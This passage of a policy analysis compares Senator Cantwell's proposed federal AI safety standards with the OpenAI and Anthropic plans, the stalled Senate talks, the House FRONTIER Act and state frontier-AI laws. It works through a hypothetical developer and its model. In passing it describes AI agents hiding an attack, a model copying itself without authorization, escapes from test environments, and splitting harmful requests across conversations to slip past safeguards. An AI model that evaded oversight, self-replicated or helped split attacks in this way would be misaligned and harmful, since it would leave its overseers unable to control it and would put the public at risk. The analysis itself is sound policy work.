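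OpenAI and Cantwell disagree on this point. Suppose CAISI finds that Heron gives useful help with a pathogen and recommends a stricter filter. Under OpenAI's plan, Alder could decline, publish the finding with an explanation, and release Heron the same day. Customers and journalists would read the finding, and if anyone later used Heron to make the pathogen, Alder's lawyers would have to explain why it had ignored a written government warning. That would be enough of a deterrent for many products, but it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, because a company that misjudges the risk can do more harm than any court could make it pay for.

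Khan, who analyzed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, also criticizes the evaluator's inability to block a release, and she points to a second weakness in the requirement. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement's effect would therefore be limited by CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could run two evaluations at once and each took two months, it would finish twelve a year. If developers released the twenty major models a year assumed earlier, at least eight would come out without a finished evaluation.

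Under Cantwell's rule, those eight models would instead have to wait if there were too few auditors. The delay would be expensive for their developers, but it would also give them a reason to lobby for a well-funded evaluator, whereas OpenAI's rule gives them a reason to prefer a slow one. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly, and nothing suggests it is insincere, but other developers under the same rule might lobby differently.

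The yearly audit would also do less than Cantwell's. It would mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and it need not happen before any particular release. Khan points out that the developer would write the framework, report on it, and decide what to leave out of the public version to protect security or trade secrets. She suggests that the developer file a complete version with a regulator, so the regulator can check the omissions.

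OpenAI's blueprint is in some ways more specific than Cantwell's framework. It would have organizations certified by CAISI periodically examine how developers use their most capable models internally and how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Cantwell's ban on unaudited releases doesn't cover either of these, although her references to development and continuous testing could allow for them. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have had no recognized safety evaluation. A model released because CAISI ran out of time to evaluate it would presumably be ineligible for government work, which gives the developer at least some reason to wait for an evaluation.

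In return, OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan thinks the real hazard of the blueprint is that Congress could displace the state laws in a day, while the evaluation methods meant to replace them may take years to develop.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's requests have changed a good deal in about a year. Its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* was mostly about disclosure. Large developers would publish a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it, summarize their test results whenever they released a model, and certify that they had followed their own rules. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations that a company failed to correct within 30 days. Intentionally false statements about compliance would be illegal.

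The 2025 proposal included no outside audit, no federal standard for how safe a model must be, and no power to stop a release. Companies would have certified their own compliance, a practice Cantwell criticized in July. The proposal also covered fewer dangers than Cantwell's. It addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act against their users' intentions, but not people using models to carry out cyberattacks, which is now the best-documented danger on Cantwell's list.

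In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a much tougher proposal. According to Khan, it would create a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release if the model failed. Anthropic therefore agrees with Cantwell, and disagrees with OpenAI, on the point that matters most to her. Its proposal goes slightly further than hers, since she has not said whether a regulator could withdraw a model that had already passed.

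That same week, the administration effectively took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market without the kind of systematic test the company was asking for. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want published rules. After the 737 MAX, though, copying aviation's methods would satisfy Cantwell only if the testers didn't work for the developer.

Google has asked for less. In its March 2025 submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan, it sought a single national framework for frontier AI and opposed disclosure rules broad enough to expose trade secrets. It also argued that a developer often can't see how its customers use a model, and so shouldn't be responsible when they misuse it. Nothing in the submission would have let the government or an auditor stop a release. Google has since accepted more scrutiny through two voluntary arrangements, its agreement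 with CAISI and the Accord, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "historic and consequential".

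## How does the proposal differ from the other federal bills?

In September 2026, John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a federal AI safety bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. Cantwell had no part in writing the bill, but according to Roll Call she had given some feedback earlier.

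The House had two texts of its own, both led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Under any of these proposals, a developer could release a model unless the government stopped it. Cantwell's proposal would instead require an auditor to approve a model before its release.

### What the senators were discussing

The senators published no text. Descriptions of the terms come from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the deliberations, according to Stan's summary of a Reuters report of 11 September.

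The bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, without listing those steps in detail. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled the scope of this power.

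They may have had fewer dangers in mind than Cantwell. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Perhaps he was only giving examples, but he left out cyberattacks and escapes from test environments, which had caused most of the alarm that summer.

Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, presumably their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. That earlier bill would have had companies with certain high-impact AI systems certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards. The committee approved it in July 2024, when Cantwell was chair. Two years later she was attacking self-certification, so the new bill's origins may partly explain her suspicion of it.

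The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had spoken of "independent judges", and other Republicans wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves. Congress could then write some of their rules into law.

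Under a duty of care, whoever runs the tests produces much of the evidence about whether a developer acted reasonably. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, ran all the tests, it would choose much of the evidence the Commerce Secretary used to judge it.

A separate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and evaluate risks that include loss of control. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their plan is similar to what Cantwell said in July about using the national laboratories, but she wants NIST to write the standards.

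### How the talks stalled

*Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Cruz had been considering 29 July for a markup of AI bills. On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. Cruz called off the markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar also came close to proposing a bill that month, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, presumably a power to restrain a company indefinitely.

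That objection is consistent with Anthropic's own June proposal, which would let the government block a release because of a failed test. An open-ended power to block releases would be closer to what the administration had just done to Anthropic's Fable 5.

At the 30 July hearing where Cantwell called for federal testing, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the recess, Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. Their effort gained some momentum in early September. LaCasse traces much of the motivation to a resignation at Anthropic, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum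 on the Hill* that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week.

Cantwell had posted her concerns on X the day before. Gold took this as a sign that senators disagreed about how far the legislation should go. According to Roll Call, she opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On 15 September she told the Senate that her colleagues should stop saying "the industry can do what it wants" and should support strong federal standards with independent testing. Three weeks later, those demands became the first two principles of her framework.

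"Light-touch" is a little unfair to the senators' bill as reported. A general power to block unsafe models would go beyond anything in current federal AI law, and Cantwell has not yet named an official who would hold such a power under her own plan. Her demand for a federal standard is a stronger criticism, because the bill would apparently have let officials block a model without first telling developers what counts as safe.

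Her objections could also reduce support in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. Some Democrats would probably follow her because she is the senior Democrat on the committee.

Republican leaders were doubtful too. On 14 September Trump called the danger a "hoax", and the next day House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could police themselves. Thune still thought the bill was the right approach but wondered whether it would get "any traction" with so much else going on. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the opportunity to act before the midterms as essentially gone. That day, as the talks were fading, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent Senate leaders their letter asking for government-set standards, the demand closest to Cantwell's.

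The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January. Cantwell published her framework eight days later, when there was no bill for it to disrupt and the terms were open to negotiation again.

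### One failure under two kinds of law

Congress has considered duties of care for other AI products. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* describes one that would require companies whose chatbots are used by many children to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In one Senate bill on AI liability, a breach of the chatbot duty would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Under the approach discussed in the Thune talks, the Commerce Secretary would apparently have been the first to decide what was reasonable and foreseeable, followed by the courts.

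To see how this differs from a detailed standard, suppose Alder's model Heron has passed the invented cyber test described earlier, in which all 300 attempts to get an attack out of the public version failed. Each attempt took place in a single conversation. The following February, a gang spends two weeks asking Heron for the parts of an attack on water utilities, one innocent-looking piece at a time, from several accounts. Heron supplies them, and the gang's attack does $1.5 billion of damage.

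Investigators then find an October memo in which an Alder engineer warned about this trick. She proposed spending $4 million a year on software to link suspicious requests across conversations, but her managers put it off.

Alder has complied with the detailed standard, which required it to show that Heron could withstand 300 attempts of a certain kind. NIST can add split requests to its next set of tests, which may protect other utilities but does not make Alder accountable for this attack.

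Under a duty of care, Alder would probably be liable. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*). Suppose a sensible engineer in October would have put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 100 per year, and the software would have stopped nearly all of them. Then *P* × *L* is $15 million and *B* is $4 million, so Alder should have bought the software.

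The result is the opposite if Alder saves a few days by making only 250 attempts, all of them fail, and nobody ever gets hurt. Alder has clearly broken the standard, and a regulator can prove it by counting the attempts. Carelessness would be much harder to prove, because 250 failed attempts put the true success rate below about 1.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for 300.

A duty of care deals better with dangers that nobody has written into a test, but a standard tells a developer more clearly in advance what it must do. For catastrophes, acting in advance matters more. Hand's formula also requires the probability of harm, *P*, and nobody has an estimate for loss of control that would withstand cross-examination.

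The senators' version would improve on ordinary negligence law by letting the Secretary ask for proof before anything went wrong. But with no standard, the Secretary would have to decide case by case how much proof was enough. Alder could not know in March what the Secretary would want in August, and a judge reviewing a decision to block Heron would have little to measure it against.

Congress could combine detailed standards with a general duty. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes employers follow detailed federal standards and gives them a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A similar AI law would catch Alder in both versions of the story. The points under Cantwell's standards heading include no general duty, and her plan would be stronger with one.

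### The two House texts

Obernolte and Trahan start from company safety frameworks, which developers would write for themselves and outsiders would check.

Their first text was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they released on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that they wanted comments before introducing a bill. The draft went well beyond frontier safety. It would, for example, have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

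Large developers would have had to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a risk is catastrophic, how they protect their model weights, how they respond to serious incidents and how they control their own use of a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they would have had to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days.

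Each large developer would also have had to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment, and again every six months. The verifier would have checked whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. CAISI's director could have ordered extra audits after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. That power would have helped with Heron's September upgrade, which took it over the danger threshold a month after release.

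The draft's government testing program was voluntary, so it would not have satisfied Cantwell. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call that it fell short of what was needed to keep Americans safe.

On 23 July, around the time OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the sponsors introduced the core of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which is stricter than the draft in some ways. Company safety frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, whereas the draft usually allowed 15 days.

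The new bill is weaker in other ways. It leaves out the draft's protections for employees who report violations, so the Alder engineer who wrote the October memo would have less protection if she took it to the government. The draft also had one verifier judge both compliance and the adequacy of safeguards for every large developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would have an annual compliance audit, but only the very largest would need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. The others could pass their audits by following a mediocre plan, as long as it met the federal minimum.

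The verifiers would apply an unusual test. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would assess whether a developer has reduced the danger enough that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose Heron brings $5 billion a year in benefits and adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. American regulators value preventing a death at very roughly $13 million, so the 100 expected deaths a year count as about $1.3 billion and Heron passes. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about $13 billion and Heron would fail.

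No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities, so the verdict would depend on the verifier's guess. The rule would also let a more useful model carry more risk. Under Cantwell's measurable standards, the auditor would not have to make this calculation. NIST would still have to make some version of it, but only once, when it set the limits for everyone.

### When could the government stop a model?

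The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision is its emergency authority, and on this point the bill is far more specific than Cantwell. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
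2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.

The developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. These limits would address much of the concern about open-ended powers, although Americans for Responsible Innovation would want the government to be in court within 72 hours.

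Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules. Willful violations would be crimes. Alder would probably obey a 90-day order, because a single continuing violation could cost it $900 million, while Heron would bring in about $490 million over the same period.

Under such a law, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not have used export controls against Fable 5 for that reason, though it might have claimed a different one. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Roll Call, the bill would let the department order shutdowns and would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

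An emergency power would still miss some cases that Cantwell's audit would cover. Suppose Alder's verifier concludes in July that Heron's safeguards against helping with pathogens are poor, but sees no sign that anyone is about to exploit them. The Secretary may well decide that the risk is not imminent. Alder might face penalties or bad publicity, but no provision in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would stop it from releasing Heron in August. Under the rule in the Senate Commerce Committee release, Alder would have to fix the safeguards and pass the audit before releasing Heron.

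The FRONTIER Act handles dangers that arise before release better than Cantwell's proposal does. If Heron became dangerous while Alder was using it only in its own offices, the Secretary could order Alder to stop. Cantwell has not proposed an emergency power for such a case. The two approaches would work well together, since an audit would catch poor safeguards before launch and an emergency order would address unexpected dangers at any stage.

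None of the four proposals in the table had become law by December 2026.

| | Cantwell's framework | Senate talks | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | NIST, with other federal agencies | Nobody in detail: developers must take reasonable steps | Each developer, in its own framework | Each developer, above a federal minimum set by a Commerce Department official |
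| Who tests or audits? | Government and outside experts test; independent auditors confirm compliance | In dispute | Licensed verifiers every six months; government testing is voluntary | Independent auditors every year; licensed verifiers also assess the largest developers |
| Can release be blocked? | Yes, until an audit confirms compliance | Yes, if the government judges the model unsafe; the company can go to court | No approval needed, but attorneys general can seek injunctions | Only by an emergency order, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
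| Who enforces? | Undecided | Probably the Commerce Secretary; details unsettled | Federal and state attorneys general | Federal and participating state attorneys general; the Commerce Secretary issues emergency orders |
| Status | Principles of October 2026, with no bill text | At a standstill by 29 September, with no published text | Discussion draft of June 2026, replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not enacted |

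## Would federal standards replace state AI laws?

Both House texts would displace some state AI laws, but Cantwell has left open whether her standards would. None of the six headings in her framework mentions state law, and neither the five points under the standards heading nor Roll Call's account of the framework mentions preemption. These omissions don't indicate her position, because a bill with her standards could override all state laws or none of them.

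In 2025, Cantwell fought a moratorium that would have stopped state AI laws with no federal rules to take their place. In September 2026, she raised concerns about the Senate talks, as Gold reported, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Neither position shows whether she would let a strong federal standard replace state AI laws. But she has accepted preemption on privacy. In April 2024, she and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a national privacy law that would have displaced most of the states' general privacy laws. It never passed. Cantwell is evidently willing to trade away some state authority, but she hasn't said what she would want in return on AI.

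### One strict state rule

Suppose Congress enacts the invented cyber standard described earlier, under which 300 attempts to get an attack out of a model's public version must all fail. One state also requires a developer to make 3,000 attempts of its own, all of which must fail, before it offers a frontier model to the state's residents. By the same arithmetic as before, passing the federal test shows that the true success rate is below about 1 percent, and passing the state test shows that it is below about 0.1 percent. Alder's model Heron passes the federal test but fails the state test because two of the 3,000 attempts succeed.

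If the federal law sets a floor, the state rule still applies, and Alder must fix Heron or keep it out of the state. Alder would probably fix it for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions. If the federal law sets a ceiling, the state rule is void and Alder can release Heron everywhere.

Congress normally creates a ceiling through express preemption, a clause in the statute that describes which state laws it displaces. The clause's effect depends heavily on its wording. A clause preempting state rules on "testing" frontier models would displace the 3,000-attempt requirement, but one preempting rules on "developing" them might not, because the state could argue that it regulates only what companies offer to its residents.

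A clause can also be temporary. If it barred enforcement for three years, the state could usually enforce its rule again afterward, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

Without a preemption clause, judges would apply conflict preemption, which displaces a state law if nobody can obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Alder can obey both laws by passing the harder test, so the state would win on the first ground. The second is less predictable. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints. Alder could argue that NIST likewise chose 300 attempts to balance safety against delay. NIST could weaken that argument by describing its number as a minimum.

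Requiring federal approval before sale, which is roughly what Cantwell's audit amounts to, doesn't settle whether state law is preempted either. The Food and Drug Administration approves both medicines and high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. The device statute has an express preemption clause, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that it blocked a patient's lawsuit over an approved catheter. The prescription drug statute has no such clause for these lawsuits, and in 2009 the Court upheld damages for a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of an approved drug. If Cantwell's bill didn't address preemption, courts might take a decade to decide which state laws it had displaced.

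### What is at stake in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three in June 2026. By July, Rep. Lori Trahan's office was listing all three as state statutes that the FRONTIER Act would affect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
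|---|---|---|---|
| Published company safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
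| Start | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Passed the legislature by early June 2026 |

Cantwell's framework would duplicate the state laws' requirements to disclose risks publicly and report incidents, but her safety standards would go much further. Under the state laws, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. Illinois also requires an outside auditor, but none of the three laws sets a minimum safety standard that a model must meet before release.

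The state laws also have gaps that a federal standard could fill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, their definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, although they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore count mainly because the agents had hidden what they were doing. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the company must keep. When someone at Alder found and deleted an unauthorized copy that Heron had made of itself, the deletion destroyed the best evidence of what had happened.

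In other respects, state laws go further than Cantwell's proposal. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations and require developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. None of Cantwell's headings mentions whistleblowers. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current ownership information on file with state agencies, which helps prosecutors identify whom to sue. If Congress displaced these statutes entirely, each of these requirements would disappear unless the federal bill replaced it.

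### The moratorium and the executive order

The 2025 moratorium would originally have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law that restricted AI models or automated decisions. The House passed it as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with some exceptions, which Cantwell dismissed as a giveaway to technology companies. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cantwell co-sponsored the amendment, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

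The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Cruz voted for removal once his deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis voted against it. The vote is better evidence that senators would not cancel state laws without getting something in return. It also mattered in practice, because a working moratorium would have left Congress with fewer state laws to use as models. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the Great American AI Act draft closely follows state laws on frontier AI.

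After Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. It called for draft legislation to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

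An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a statute or a victory in court. One of its main legal arguments, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. SB 53 doesn't favor Californian developers over those in other states, so it looks at least as defensible.

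The order may still discourage legislators in a state that needs the broadband money. The White House followed it in March 2026 with recommendations to Congress, including one against any new federal rulemaking body for AI. ANSI reported that the White House preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. If Congress followed both the order and the recommendations, developers would face fewer state rules and no new federal regulator.

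### The clauses on offer

The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have exempted generally applicable laws, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower, but the office's summary lists no expiry date for it. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill would expressly preserve state laws that protect minors, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and rules for a state's own purchases. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, contrasts these three areas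 with the earlier draft's "blanket development-side rule".

The difference is easiest to see with some invented state rules.

| Invented state rule | Could the state enforce it under the Great American AI Act draft? | Under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer must make 3,000 attempts of its own before release, and all must fail | Probably not for three years | Possibly |
| A developer must report serious incidents within 24 hours | Unclear | No |
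| Hospitals may use only models that a state office has checked | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots must remind children that they are not human | Probably | Yes |
| An injured person can sue a careless developer | Yes | Yes |
| An injured person can sue a careless licensed auditor | No | No, except for willful misconduct |

The FRONTIER Act's clause may not apply to the limit on successful attacks in the first row, because that limit is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. If the state required an outside laboratory to run the same 3,000 attempts, the rule would look like independent verification, and the clause would probably displace it. The state could therefore require a harder test but not an independent tester, which is roughly the reverse of what most safety advocates would choose.

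Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause matches preemption to the functions that the bill performs. If Congress added Cantwell's federal safety standards to the bill and kept that principle, states would lose their power over safety limits as well.

The word "new" could also lead to disputes. The office names SB 53 and the other two laws as targets of the clause, but California could argue that obligations already in force are not new. Congress would leave less room for dispute if it listed the sections of state law it meant to displace.

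The draft's line between development and deployment is harder to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws cover both. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably remain in force, but a rule that made them train or test the underlying model differently might not. Incident reporting also involves both stages, since an agent can escape before or after release.

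The last row of the table comes from provisions outside the preemption clauses. Both texts would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over harm caused by models they had examined. Under the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that immunity covers claims under both state and federal law. Damages for death or serious injury could be recovered only through a federal suit, with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. The immunity would help attract verifiers to a risky business, but it would also remove a reason for them to be careful, and the developers would choose and pay them.

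In exchange, states would help with enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could receive the verifiers' reports and sue a very large developer that broke the verification rules. The state would normally have to notify the federal attorney general first. A federal suit over the same violations would block a new state suit and pause an existing one. The pause would end if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. But an administration friendly to Alder could perhaps bring a weak case and settle it, leaving the state with no claim to pursue.

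It is unclear how much state law the Senate talks would have overridden, but Cruz wanted a federal law to address state AI laws, and Cantwell's September objection suggests that the issue was under discussion. A broad ban on stricter state rules would have fit poorly with the duty of care they were discussing, because the state with the 3,000-attempt rule would have had to give it up and the federal law would have contained no number to replace it.

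Any of these clauses would create a timing problem if Congress combined it with standards that NIST has yet to write. If a law barred state laws for three years from 1 March 2027, and the federal standards were ready two years after that date, developers would have no binding safety rules on those subjects from either level of government until March 2029. The bar would expire in March 2030, when the federal standards had been in force for only one year.

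### The case for one national rule

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, reviews Cantwell's framework for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute". He argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. He may have privacy in mind, since about twenty states have general privacy laws and Congress has passed none. Cruz makes a similar complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

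Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, made a more detailed version of the argument in his own draft statute. He is most concerned about state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate or release models. He argues that these rules fragment safety practices and burden startups and open-source projects most. His draft would let states keep their authority over how people use AI, as well as their ordinary consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws.

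So far, the state frontier laws don't fit this description well. A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets the deadline in all three states, and one public safety framework can satisfy all of them with modest changes. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws in this area, but even it refers to an "emerging consensus" among them. The revenue thresholds in California and New York also exempt nearly all startups from the main duties.

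The worry about future state laws is more serious. If four states each required a separate audit before release, the fees would come to perhaps $4 million, a small expense for Alder. But if each audit took 90 days and the auditors worked one after another, Alder would lose nearly $2 billion in sales, based on the figures used earlier. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits or by treating federal compliance as proof of state compliance. California's law allows something similar for incident reports. State officials can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. Other states don't have to do the same, so a developer planning a release can't count on it.

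Another argument for preemption is that one large state can end up making policy for the country. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a strict limit in California would affect customers in Ohio who had no vote on it. The dangers on Cantwell's list also cross state lines, and no state has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon. These are good reasons for a national standard, but they don't by themselves justify barring states from setting stricter ones, because people in California also bear the risk if the federal standard is too weak.

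The argument for a federal ceiling is strongest where a state rule would interfere with a federal one. If federal experts kept part of a bioweapons test secret and a state required its publication, Alder could not obey both governments. Even then, ordinary conflict preemption would probably override the state rule without a broad preemption clause.

### The case for a floor

In their September letter asking for government-set standards, ARI and its allies also urged senators to set a strong federal floor and let states add to it. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed the letter as an individual.

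They have good reason to fear a weak federal replacement. A ceiling makes everyone depend on one regulator, and CAISI, the obvious candidate to do the technical work, is still short of money and staff. If Congress adopted Cantwell's standards with a ceiling, and a later administration raised the permitted rate of successful attacks from 1 percent to 5 percent or stopped bringing cases, California could only sue or wait for an election. With a floor, it could respond within a year.

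States can also try policies before Congress does. Illinois included independent audits of frontier developers in a bill before Congress had passed anything comparable. If the audits work badly, other governments can learn from the mistake with limited harm. Supporters of preemption can fairly answer that this is a poor experiment, since a rule that changes a model everywhere leaves no unaffected states for comparison. That objection applies to safety limits, but less to reporting deadlines or whistleblower protection, where a state can find out whether a rule is workable without changing the model.

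Strong federal standards would weaken the case for many state rules. If NIST uses classified data to test whether each covered model can help with pathogens, a state test of the same thing adds delay and probably not much safety. There would still be a case for letting states enforce the standards, because a good standard does little if the only official who can enforce it chooses not to. There would also be a case for state rules on subjects that Congress had left out.

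ARI's own position is more flexible than the letter it signed. It would accept narrow preemption in return for a strong federal framework, provided states keep their full authority until that framework is law and in operation. This condition would remove the two-year gap in the example above. It would also give developers a reason to want NIST to finish quickly, whereas immediate preemption would reward them for delaying the agency's work.

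### Is preemption the price of Republican votes?

Cruz, who decides whether a bill gets a markup, would probably insist on preempting state laws. Both House texts combine new duties for developers with limits on the states, and each has a Republican and a Democrat as lead sponsors. Blackburn, the Republican who led the fight against the moratorium, has also moved toward preemption. She has since proposed her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose full name includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". In 2025 she seems to have objected less to preemption than to how little Congress was offering in return.

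Some Republicans might not demand a ceiling, or might accept a narrow one. Josh Hawley also opposed the moratorium and now wants compulsory federal testing. But Cantwell would also have to keep the votes of Democrats who see the state laws as the only protection in force, and a bill that canceled SB 53 on the day of enactment would give them an easy reason to vote no.

Congress could replace only the state safety tests for dangers that NIST's standards already cover, rather than all state AI laws. The change would take effect the day independent audits begin and would leave whistleblower rules, lawsuits and state enforcement in place. Congress could also let the state tests return if the Commerce Department failed to update a standard for, say, two years. Cruz might reject those terms as too narrow, but they would give Alder one safety test to pass instead of several, which answers the most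 substantial part of his complaint about a patchwork.

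## What would it take for the standards to become law?

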